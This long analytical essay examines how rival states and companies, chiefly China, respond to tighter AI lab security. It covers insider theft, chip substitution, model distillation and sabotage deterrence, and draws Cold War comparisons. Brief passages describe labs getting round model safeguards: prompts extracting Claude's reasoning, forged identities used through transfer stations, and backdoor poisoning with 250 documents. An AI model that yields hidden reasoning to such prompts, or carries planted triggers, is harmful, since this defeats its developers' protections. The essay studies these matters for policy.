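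None of these cases is evidence that hardening leads rivals to recruit insiders. Ding began copying files in May 2022, three years before Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections, and he seems to have acted on his own initiative. But court cases only involve people who were caught, and a competent intelligence service would try to recruit people who leave less evidence than Ding did. The lack of a proven state operation at an AI lab is therefore only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

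### The Soviet collection programme

The Soviet Union collected Western technology on a large scale. Its Military Industrial Commission gathered requests from the weapons ministries and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. The West learned how this worked from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's technology directorate, who gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents in 1981 and 1982. The French code-named him Farewell.

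The 1985 US government report *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* estimated that Soviet collectors met about a third of the requests each year and that thousands of military research projects benefited. Much of the material was openly available, but some came from insiders. William Bell, an American radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was short of money, sold secret documents to Polish intelligence, which shared them with Moscow. He received a little more than $100,000, far less than it would have cost to develop the technology.

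The Farewell papers cannot show whether this programme helped against SDI, because Vetrov stopped spying a year before Reagan's speech. The programme probably did not help much, since the countermeasures of 1987 mostly used proven Soviet technology. Moscow might have gained more from knowing how little SDI had achieved, but its spies either did not learn this or could not convince their superiors.

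American deception may have contributed. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan the response to Farewell, wrote in 1996 that the Pentagon had fed the Soviet collectors misleading information, including on space defence. He gave few details and had an interest in presenting the operation as a success.

### What recruitment costs the rival

Once a target suspects theft, it can plant false material, so the recruiter has to check everything it receives. This would probably be a smaller problem for a rival AI lab than it was for a Soviet ministry, because researchers can often test a stolen training method on a small model before spending heavily on it. But some methods matter only at large scale, where a test could cost millions of dollars.

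The recruit may also deliver nothing useful. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A start-up that had relied on Ding would have taken a considerable legal risk for files it would still have needed a large engineering team to exploit.

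A recruiter can have disloyal insiders of its own. Vetrov, who worked inside the Soviet programme for stealing technology, did it more damage than any security measure at the companies it stole from. He identified more than 200 Soviet officers who collected technology abroad, and in April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials.

Criminal law mostly punishes the employee. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, received a 46-month sentence, according to the Justice Department. Some of the stolen technology was for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking missiles, so modern missile defence has the same insider problem as AI labs.

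Foreign buyers are much harder to punish. In July 2026 the US government dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Walter Liew, the American businessman accused of selling Pangang the secrets, was originally sentenced to 15 years in prison.

Sanctions are quicker. In October 2026 the US government imposed them on Ding's company and four entities connected with one of its Chinese backers (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Americans may no longer make significant investments in any of the five. This could hurt a start-up that wants foreign money, but would matter much less to a laboratory funded by the Chinese state. For such a rival, the main cost of recruiting insiders is probably the money it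 must pay them to risk prison.

### What vetting costs the lab

Vetting is difficult because very few employees are spies. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people with sensitive access, and four of them pass secrets to a rival. Suppose also that screening catches three-quarters of the spies and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of everyone else, which is probably more accurate than real screening. It would flag three spies and about 40 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

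Screening staff from rival countries more closely would put a large part of a lab's workforce under suspicion. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. Screening by nationality would also have missed Bell, Levandowski and Williams.

The US government's China Initiative, which pursued economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, is a warning. Saunders wrote in the Daily Journal that it drew criticism for catching innocent people and companies. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, was charged under the initiative with hiding his Chinese ties from NASA. The judge acquitted him partly because NASA's funding rules were so unclear that he might not have known they applied to him, according to the American Institute of Physics.

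Judge Chhabria had a similar worry about the prosecution of Ding, who did steal from his employer. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, the judge said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

A lab can avoid some of this by limiting access according to people's jobs, with the same rules for everyone. That slows research, but managers don't have to guess who is disloyal, and it limits the damage from insiders they would have missed.

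Suspicion can also drive people to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government took away his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies, then restricted his movements until it let him leave for China in 1955. There he led the development of China's first ballistic missiles.

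## Can rivals replace what they are denied?

A rival that can't buy, copy or steal what it needs may try to make it at home, which is called domestic substitution. China is the main test case, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and the best American models. By late 2026 China could design usable AI chips and train strong models, but it could not make nearly enough of the chips.

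### Chip design

Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, the Ascend series. Epoch AI compared them with chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, and found Huawei behind in both quality and quantity:

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of leading chip, low-precision arithmetic | 2 petaFLOPS (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaFLOPS (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | up to 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
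| Estimated chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Estimated computing power made in 2026 | 880,000 H100 equivalents | 23 million H100 equivalents |

A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The last row converts each company's output into the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would match its speed on paper. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as fast, so their total computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, it is 6 per cent.

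The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller per dollar. Epoch assumes that the best Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips may be cheaper. *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, a Wccftech article citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's 2026 AI chip revenue at about $12 billion. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is about $8,000 each, although most of them are not the top version.

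Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the company planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links, so it works well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the software does this.

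In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind them until at least 2030.

### Chip manufacture

SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and China cannot buy them. SMIC uses older machines and prints fine layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. JP Morgan estimates, according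 to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Huawei Ascend processors. TSMC needs about three for a similar chip.

Defects limit how large a chip SMIC can make economically. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is:

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

Here *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch uses the example of a phone chip measuring 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 per cent of such chips work. At the same defect rate, 18 per cent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 35 per cent of pieces measuring 400. Huawei built its 2025 processor from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres and the Ascend 950 from two of about 400, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. The smaller pieces leave less room for circuits on each chip.

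Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei could make millions of Ascend processors with at most 20,000 of them. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both could be right if Huawei gets most of what it needs and the shortage falls on smaller designers.

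SMIC was already using 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). It can't expand quickly because some equipment takes more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

China is trying to replace the machines as well. Fortune (2026) relays a report that an unnamed Chinese company has begun making immersion machines, the most advanced kind below EUV. SMIC still packs in only half as many transistors as TSMC, which makes it hard to accept the claim by an analyst in Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, from the state-run Global Times, that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". MERICS, a German research institute on China, has put SMIC about five years behind, and Epoch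 doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor is useful only if data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Epoch considers HBM Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026 and estimates where the memory for this year's Ascends came from:

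| Memory | Processor | Number of processors |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before US controls | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

By these estimates, a third of Huawei's processors relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The smuggling estimate is highly speculative.

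Huawei designed its 950PR processor to work around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory. The 950PR has slower memory and specialises in processing prompts, so Huawei can save HBM for processors that generate answers. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch thinks it is probably closer to the kind used in phones and laptops.

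CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is the country's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that CXMT aimed to mass-produce HBM3 by the end of 2026 and to devote 60,000 wafers a month to it. HBM3 is a generation behind the best foreign products on sale in 2025. Epoch uses an estimate of half as many wafers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, so even Epoch's figure of 240,000 processors may be too high.

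Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, because it would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, CXMT's expansion should cut the difference in HBM supply to 11 times, but better Nvidia chips should raise the difference in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving an overall gap of about 100 times. More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal, but it would still be far behind Nvidia.

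### Software

Programmers need software that divides a model among thousands of chips and keeps them all busy. Epoch notes that changing only the program that served a model raised the model's output almost fivefold on one Nvidia system.

Nvidia's software, CUDA, is far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Each Chinese chip company also has its own tools. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads said that making developers adapt to each company's tools would cost too much.

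This bottleneck may be easier to remove than the others, because Huawei needs programmers and demanding customers, not forbidden machines. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and Chinese labs short of Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report faults in it. In its 2025 keynote, *Huawei's Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the company said customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models.

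### Which chips Chinese labs use

Chinese chips now have about half of China's AI chip market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, giving it 34 per cent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said the company had "dropped to zero" in China. His statement is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures because IDC did not say which Nvidia models it counted. The figures also count every chip equally, regardless of speed.

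Nvidia still dominates the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). But the delivery company Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, and Florian Brand, who tracks open models, thinks this is very likely true (Lambert and Brand, *Open models recap*). The software company iFlytek says the same of its Spark-X2.6. In July the computer maker Sugon opened a cluster designed for more than 100,000 Chinese chips (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

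Chinese chips have spread faster for running models than for training them, which is more demanding. Huawei's Ascend 950PR supports the number format that DeepSeek V4 uses, so V4 is well suited to Huawei's hardware, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that Chinese labs also use American chips through foreign cloud services and have physically carried training data to computing centres in Southeast Asia.

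Some foreign chips have a legal route into China. In January 2026 the US government began considering licence applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to the news site Forkast, a chip can qualify if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, is below 21,000. Based on Epoch's figures, an H100 scores about 15,800, a B300 about 54,000 and an Ascend 950 about 8,000. The US government was therefore willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips about twice as fast as Huawei's best. Sellers must also accept shipment caps and independent testing. In November the Speaker of the House said that support for limiting chip exports was growing in Congress.

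### Following with less computing power

A lab can stay fairly close to the leaders without matching their computing power by learning from their successes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers spread ideas by publishing papers, gossiping and changing jobs, and how competitors can learn from a new product alone that an idea is worth pursuing. Imitations of OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared within months, and some used several times less computing power. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

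Suppose a leading lab tests 20 ideas using 5 units of computing power each, finds two that work, and trains its final model with 20 more units, for a total of 120. A follower that knows which two ideas worked can test those and train the same model with 30 units. It would probably need the full 120, like the leader, to discover the next two ideas first.

Real followers save less than this. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Even a lab that immediately understood a competitor's method might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

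Leading is harder because it takes large, expensive tests to show that some methods work. Others, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more as training runs get bigger. Leading labs can also run more of their own best models to speed up research. Scarcity encourages invention, and DeepSeek has produced several efficient methods, but leading labs can adopt these too. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch thinks copying methods and distilling models can narrow such a gap but probably cannot close it.

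Lambert had expected Chinese open models to fall further behind, but they didn't. He now suspects that Chinese labs get more from their money, perhaps because salaries and other costs are lower. Brand points out that they also have far fewer users to serve, which leaves more chips for research. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it simply helps to be catching up rather than advancing the frontier.

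### Training data and researchers

China has no particular advantage in training data. The blog Interconnected, reporting on visits to most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, found no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and other professionals to write and check examples. One lab had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work too poor to use. By July, however, Lambert was hearing of new Chinese data companies and of labs that wanted to buy from them. This business needs customers and skilled workers but no restricted technology, so China can probably build it much sooner than EUV machines.

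China's researchers are good enough to train strong models, but American labs pay better. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, American pay is still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If more of them came home, China could more easily replace foreign experts.

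### Open-weight models

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it would release the weights later that month. Brand found that K3 wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's coding system, though its code missed some unusual cases.

Publishing a model's weights helps a lab that is short of chips. Moonshot's own service could not keep up with demand for K3, but once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own hardware. Developers can also adapt it for specialised work at no cost to Moonshot. Customers who run their own copy do not have to worry that a government will cut them off, as Washington did with Fable 5 in June. The disadvantages are that competitors can study the model and other companies can sell access to it.

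At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, President Xi Jinping committed China to openness and open source, though without a detailed plan. Alibaba said that its next large Qwen model would have open weights, after signs earlier in the year that it was moving towards closed releases. But Chinese labs had been publishing weights for business reasons long before the speech, and MiniMax had been making its licences more restrictive.

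Open-weight models still need chips to run. According to Brand, just loading K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300s. A country that gives away such models may win users abroad while increasing demand for the American hardware that runs them.

### Is substitution a cheap counter?

Replacing Nvidia and TSMC is slow and expensive. The memory maker CXMT, founded in 2016, was still not making HBM in volume ten years later. Its home city, Hefei, put up roughly $2 billion, 80 per cent of the company's first 18 billion yuan, and supported it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. By comparison, a lab might buy 151 million exchanges with Claude on the grey market for a few million dollars.

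Domestic substitution is also a symmetric response, because it builds the same kind of thing that the rival has. It resembles the Soviet missile-defence programmes of 1985 more than the countermeasures of 1987. This comparison is an inference, and it does not fit all of China's effort. Huawei gets around a shortage by using cheaper memory for reading prompts, and open weights reduce the value of controlling access. But most of the money goes into making Chinese versions of foreign chips and machines.

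China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips is also mainly a response to export controls, and there is little sign that better security at AI labs started it. China would want to replace the chips even if no lab had tightened its security. Hardening does give Chinese labs another reason to improve their own models.

The best argument for spending so much on substitutes is that they take away the other side's leverage. A lab that distils Claude still depends on Anthropic continuing to release models and failing to catch it, while a lab with its own chips, data and methods can't be cut off in the same way. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. Analysts quoted by the Global Times say substitution is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

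Domestic chips can also earn money, which a Soviet missile shield could not have done. A chip programme may therefore make sense as industrial policy even if it looks like a wasteful way to match Nvidia. CXMT's revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, because ordinary memory was scarce and expensive. SMIC's profit more than doubled. China exported $341 billion of chips in the first ten months of the year, although most were presumably not AI processors.

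A substitute can, however, leave a rival dependent on a different foreign technology. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's low transistor density by stacking circuits, starting with its phone chips in 2026 and its AI processors in 2030. That requires machines that bond chips very precisely, and the Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of one important type. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. American controls do not cover most of these machines for now, but governments could restrict them too.

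### Would losing models or chips hurt more?

The Interconnected blog argues that losing access to American models would be only a "temporary setback" for some Chinese labs. In this view, labs distil because they lack good data, and a Chinese data industry would fill the gap. Independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most, while labs inside large technology companies could get data from their own businesses. The claim about large companies now looks weaker, since Anthropic later attributed the largest number of exchanges it counted to Alibaba. A large company may have plenty of shopping data and still want examples of good programming. The broader argument remains plausible, for the reasons beren gave.

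Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, calls China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that stops it from overtaking the United States in AI. A rival needs chips whether it trains on distilled answers, tests a stolen or published method, or runs a model whose weights it has copied. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. China's share may understate the computing power its labs can use, because some of them rent chips abroad.

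Smuggling and renting loosen the limit but do not remove it. Lambert believes that Chinese labs' access to foreign chips grew substantially in the months before July 2026. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Assuming very fast growth in Chinese memory production, Epoch roughly estimates Huawei's output in 2030 at 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

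## When does a rival go round a defence instead of matching it?

China is trying both to match American chips and to get round the limits on American models. The Soviet Union also tried both approaches in 1985, but by 1987 it relied mainly on countermeasures. Five circumstances seem to have helped it change course. Soviet leaders could reach their goal without a shield of their own, and their engineers already had the skills to build countermeasures. They also had years before the United States could deploy anything. The arms talks offered a political alternative, and the lobby for a matching programme was losing support. This list is an inference from Podvig's account of one country's decisions, so it cannot show that any of the five was essential.

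Applying the list to AI labs is a further inference. No one seems to have published a comparison of ways round SDI with ways round lab security, and writers on AI rivalry more often borrow from nuclear deterrence. *The New Star War?*, a newsletter essay on AI competition, does open with Reagan's 1983 speech and says the speech ignited an arms race in missile defence, but Podvig's history of the Soviet projects gives that claim little support.

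### Does the rival need what the lab has?

The Soviet Union only had to get enough warheads through a missile shield to deter an attack, so working decoys were enough to counter the shield. A rival that wants a model as good as the leading lab's has no similarly simple way to get one.

How much this matters depends on the rival's aim. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is racing to spread free models that are good enough for many uses. A lab with China's aim can do well while staying a few months behind the leaders. Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team on AI and cybersecurity, points out that China itself blocks American AI services. As of April 2026, it had also bought none of the AI chips that the US had recently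 agreed to sell it.

But some Chinese developers want more than reach. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Chinese companies, like American ones, openly say they are trying to build systems that greatly outperform human experts.

A government may have different aims from its companies, such as making sure that no other country gains a decisive military lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI lead might bring military dominance only if it were very large. A country might then be safe one step behind the leader but not fifteen. If that is right, the Chinese government is in a similar position to the Soviet one, because it can protect itself without having the best model.

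The resemblance is weaker when a single model gives its owner an immediate advantage, as Mythos Preview did in finding security flaws. Lohn says that because Anthropic withheld the model, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But AI companies were also holding a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which a spy could steal and exploit without running any model. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack organisations that are slow to install it. Lohn does not call these asymmetric responses, but both would give a rival some of the benefit of a model that the lab had withheld.

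### Skills and time

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union returned to its "core competency" when it gave up copying SDI. Its engineers had been building missiles for decades and already had a working anti-satellite system. Distillation also suits the skills of Chinese labs, which already train strong models of their own.

Stealing know-how has usually been harder than stealing designs. A company with stolen designs for an EUV machine would still lack the experience engineers need to keep it running. Lohn expects AI agents to make this know-how easier to steal, because companies are writing down what their staff know so that agents can use it, and hackers can copy those records. A lab that hands more of its research to agents may therefore become less secure.

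Soviet designers had until about the mid-1990s to prepare countermeasures, so the leadership could leave most of them on paper. A rival would also have years to prepare for a lab that could keep out the most capable states. *Against racing to AGI* put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on RAND's security scale in 2025 and considered it very unlikely that quick fixes could get them to level 4 or 5 within months. Access to a model can disappear much faster, as it did for Fable 5 customers in June 2026.

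A rival also cannot keep distillation in reserve, as Moscow did with its modular missile. A model's old answers lose value as models improve, and the rival cannot collect new ones once the lab stops selling access. A rival that expects tighter security therefore has a reason to copy as much as possible beforehand. Alibaba's use of Claude seems to have grown after Anthropic complained to the Senate in June. That would fit this motive, but the company may just have wanted more data for its next model.

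### Talks and lobbies

The revived arms talks gave Soviet sceptics an alternative to the industry's plan for a matching shield, and then drew political support away from the weapons programmes. Podvig also found that in the second half of 1987 the Party's defence industry department constantly discussed how efficiently the country spent its military budget. These discussions probably hurt the most expensive projects.

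China's leaders have less of an alternative. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) mentions that the American and Chinese presidents have agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. But no treaty limits AI as the ABM Treaty limited missile defence, so China has no bargain to protect by holding back.

The lobby for matching is also stronger in China than it was in the Soviet Union of 1987. Chinese chipmakers have customers and profits, and Lohn says the government promotes domestic chips even when this causes shortages. Fudan University predicted in May that American curbs on distillation would leave Chinese developers short of good synthetic data at first, then push them to innovate faster. The university was arguing China's side of the dispute, and it is too early to check the forecast. Still, advocates of self-reliance can use every new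 restriction to argue their case, much as Soviet weapons designers used SDI.

Soviet ministries also shared one state budget. When money ran short, officials kept the cheap and practical projects and dropped the beam weapons. In China, AI companies pay for distillation, while the state, investors and customers pay for chips, so China faces less pressure to choose between them. It is therefore likely to keep doing both, as the Soviet Union did in 1985.

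### Which actions were responses to lab security?

A rival's action can be a response to hardening only if the hardening, or at least a warning of it, came first. Even then, something else may have caused the action.

| Action | Date | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign against US technology companies | 2009 | General demand for foreign technology |
| Founding of the memory maker CXMT | 2016 | Industrial policy |
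| Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files | May 2022 to April 2023 | Personal gain |
| Distillation of American models | From at least late 2024 | Competition and a shortage of chips and data |
| Use of transfer stations to reach Claude | Disclosed in February 2026 | Bans on access from China |
| DeepSeek's prompts asking Claude to explain its reasoning | Disclosed in February 2026 | Labs' practice of showing only summaries |
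| Zhipu's switch from Fable 5 to weaker models | Mid-2026 | Fable's safeguards |

The last two actions are the clearest responses to something a lab did to protect itself, and both involve a model's outputs. None of the actions looks like a response to better protection of weights. According to Wildeford and Bearman, four months before Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

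Transfer stations are a less clear case. They exist because American companies do not sell to China, and a lab could refuse to sell there without guarding its secrets. But labs enforce the ban with identity checks, so the forged documents and recruited strangers are partly a response to hardening.

Rivals may still care how well labs protect their weights. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. If they were right, weights were not yet secure enough to make a determined government try something other than theft. The simplest explanation for why Chinese companies used distillation anyway is that a company can do it alone, whereas stealing weights would probably require a state intelligence service, which might not share them. A service that had already stolen some would also have good reason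 to keep the theft secret.

Lohn expects the motive for theft to grow as models become more useful for hacking. His argument about Mythos suggests that restricting a model's release can itself encourage theft, although he gives no case of this happening. He also suggests that China may hesitate to rely on a stolen or distilled model if it worries about foreign control, because the model could have been tampered with. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using only 250 documents, and code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

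### China's warning

On 9 September 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry meant diplomatic retaliation, not technical measures like the Soviet decoys and anti-satellite weapons. It did not say how it would retaliate, and Xinhua's report of the statement does not mention lab security.

The ministry had given a similar warning on 27 July, after senior US officials talked of investigating Chinese companies and perhaps sanctioning them. Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry promised to take "all necessary measures". Both warnings were about what the US government might do.

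Wildeford and Bearman had proposed that Washington add the companies to the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to them, and use a law on trade secret theft to sanction both the companies and the proxy services that helped them. In April a House committee approved a bill against model theft, along with two bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. That same month, Lohn told the commission that nobody could be certain distillation broke existing US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

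If a lab quietly improves its identity checks, Beijing has little to retaliate against. Sanctions for the same copying would be much more likely to provoke retaliation. The ministry coupled its warning with a statement that it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States. Gorbachev's letter to Reagan in December 1985 also combined a threat with an appeal to negotiate, but he described the weapons he had in mind. The ministry's warning was vaguer, so it is weak evidence that China has a plan.

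### Would a confident rival accept hardening?

Podvig argues that Soviet leaders became more willing to cut missiles once they were confident that the rest could get through a missile defence. The closest parallel in AI comes from a debate about sabotage.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects through hacking, covert damage or, as a last resort, missile strikes. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and hope the threat would persuade governments to hold back and negotiate.

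Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone (70 per cent).
- China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 per cent).
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

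On one researcher's estimates, the chance that all three claims hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Lab security matters to the second claim, which Delaney doubts partly because China may expect to follow quickly, perhaps by stealing weights. The United States would then have no decisive lead for China to prevent. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently from someone who helped write "Superintelligence Strategy", calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

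Hardening gives a rival more reason to attack but less ability to do so, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. If hardening took away China's hope of keeping up and raised the second probability to 80 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 34 per cent. But many of the same measures also make sabotage harder, and if they reduced the second probability to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 17 per cent. The 80 and 40 per cent figures are invented for illustration.

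The Soviet case suggests that a rival will tolerate a defence if it still has a reliable way to protect itself. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind American ones, and there is no public evidence that they reached that level with stolen weights. Protecting only the weights better would therefore close a route that China is not known to depend on, and Beijing could probably tolerate that. It would have much more reason for alarm if it lost access to outputs, chips and new research methods at once while the American lead was growing.

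The Soviet Union's cheap countermeasures were calming partly because most of them were never deployed. Podvig thinks the nuclear balance would have become less stable if the Soviet Union had deployed its anti-satellite weapons and advanced missiles. Chinese companies, by contrast, are already distilling American models, and every distillation campaign gives Washington a new grievance, so a workaround that reassures Beijing can also make relations worse.

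Distillation may also lead American officials to overestimate China and plan badly if it makes Chinese models look more independently developed than they are. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### What if the cheap routes closed?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend against hardening AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. They argue that if a country hardened its project while refusing demands for openness and negotiation, other countries would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models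 or disrupting their development. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want labs to pursue level 5 security, though he doesn't say which he prefers.

*Against racing to AGI* describes a similar danger. If labs could resist hacking and covert sabotage, a government that wanted to stop one could threaten it only with missiles. A false belief about what was happening in one data centre could then start a nuclear war. Delaney notes that one reason for China to hold back is that its long-range missiles apparently could not carry out a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

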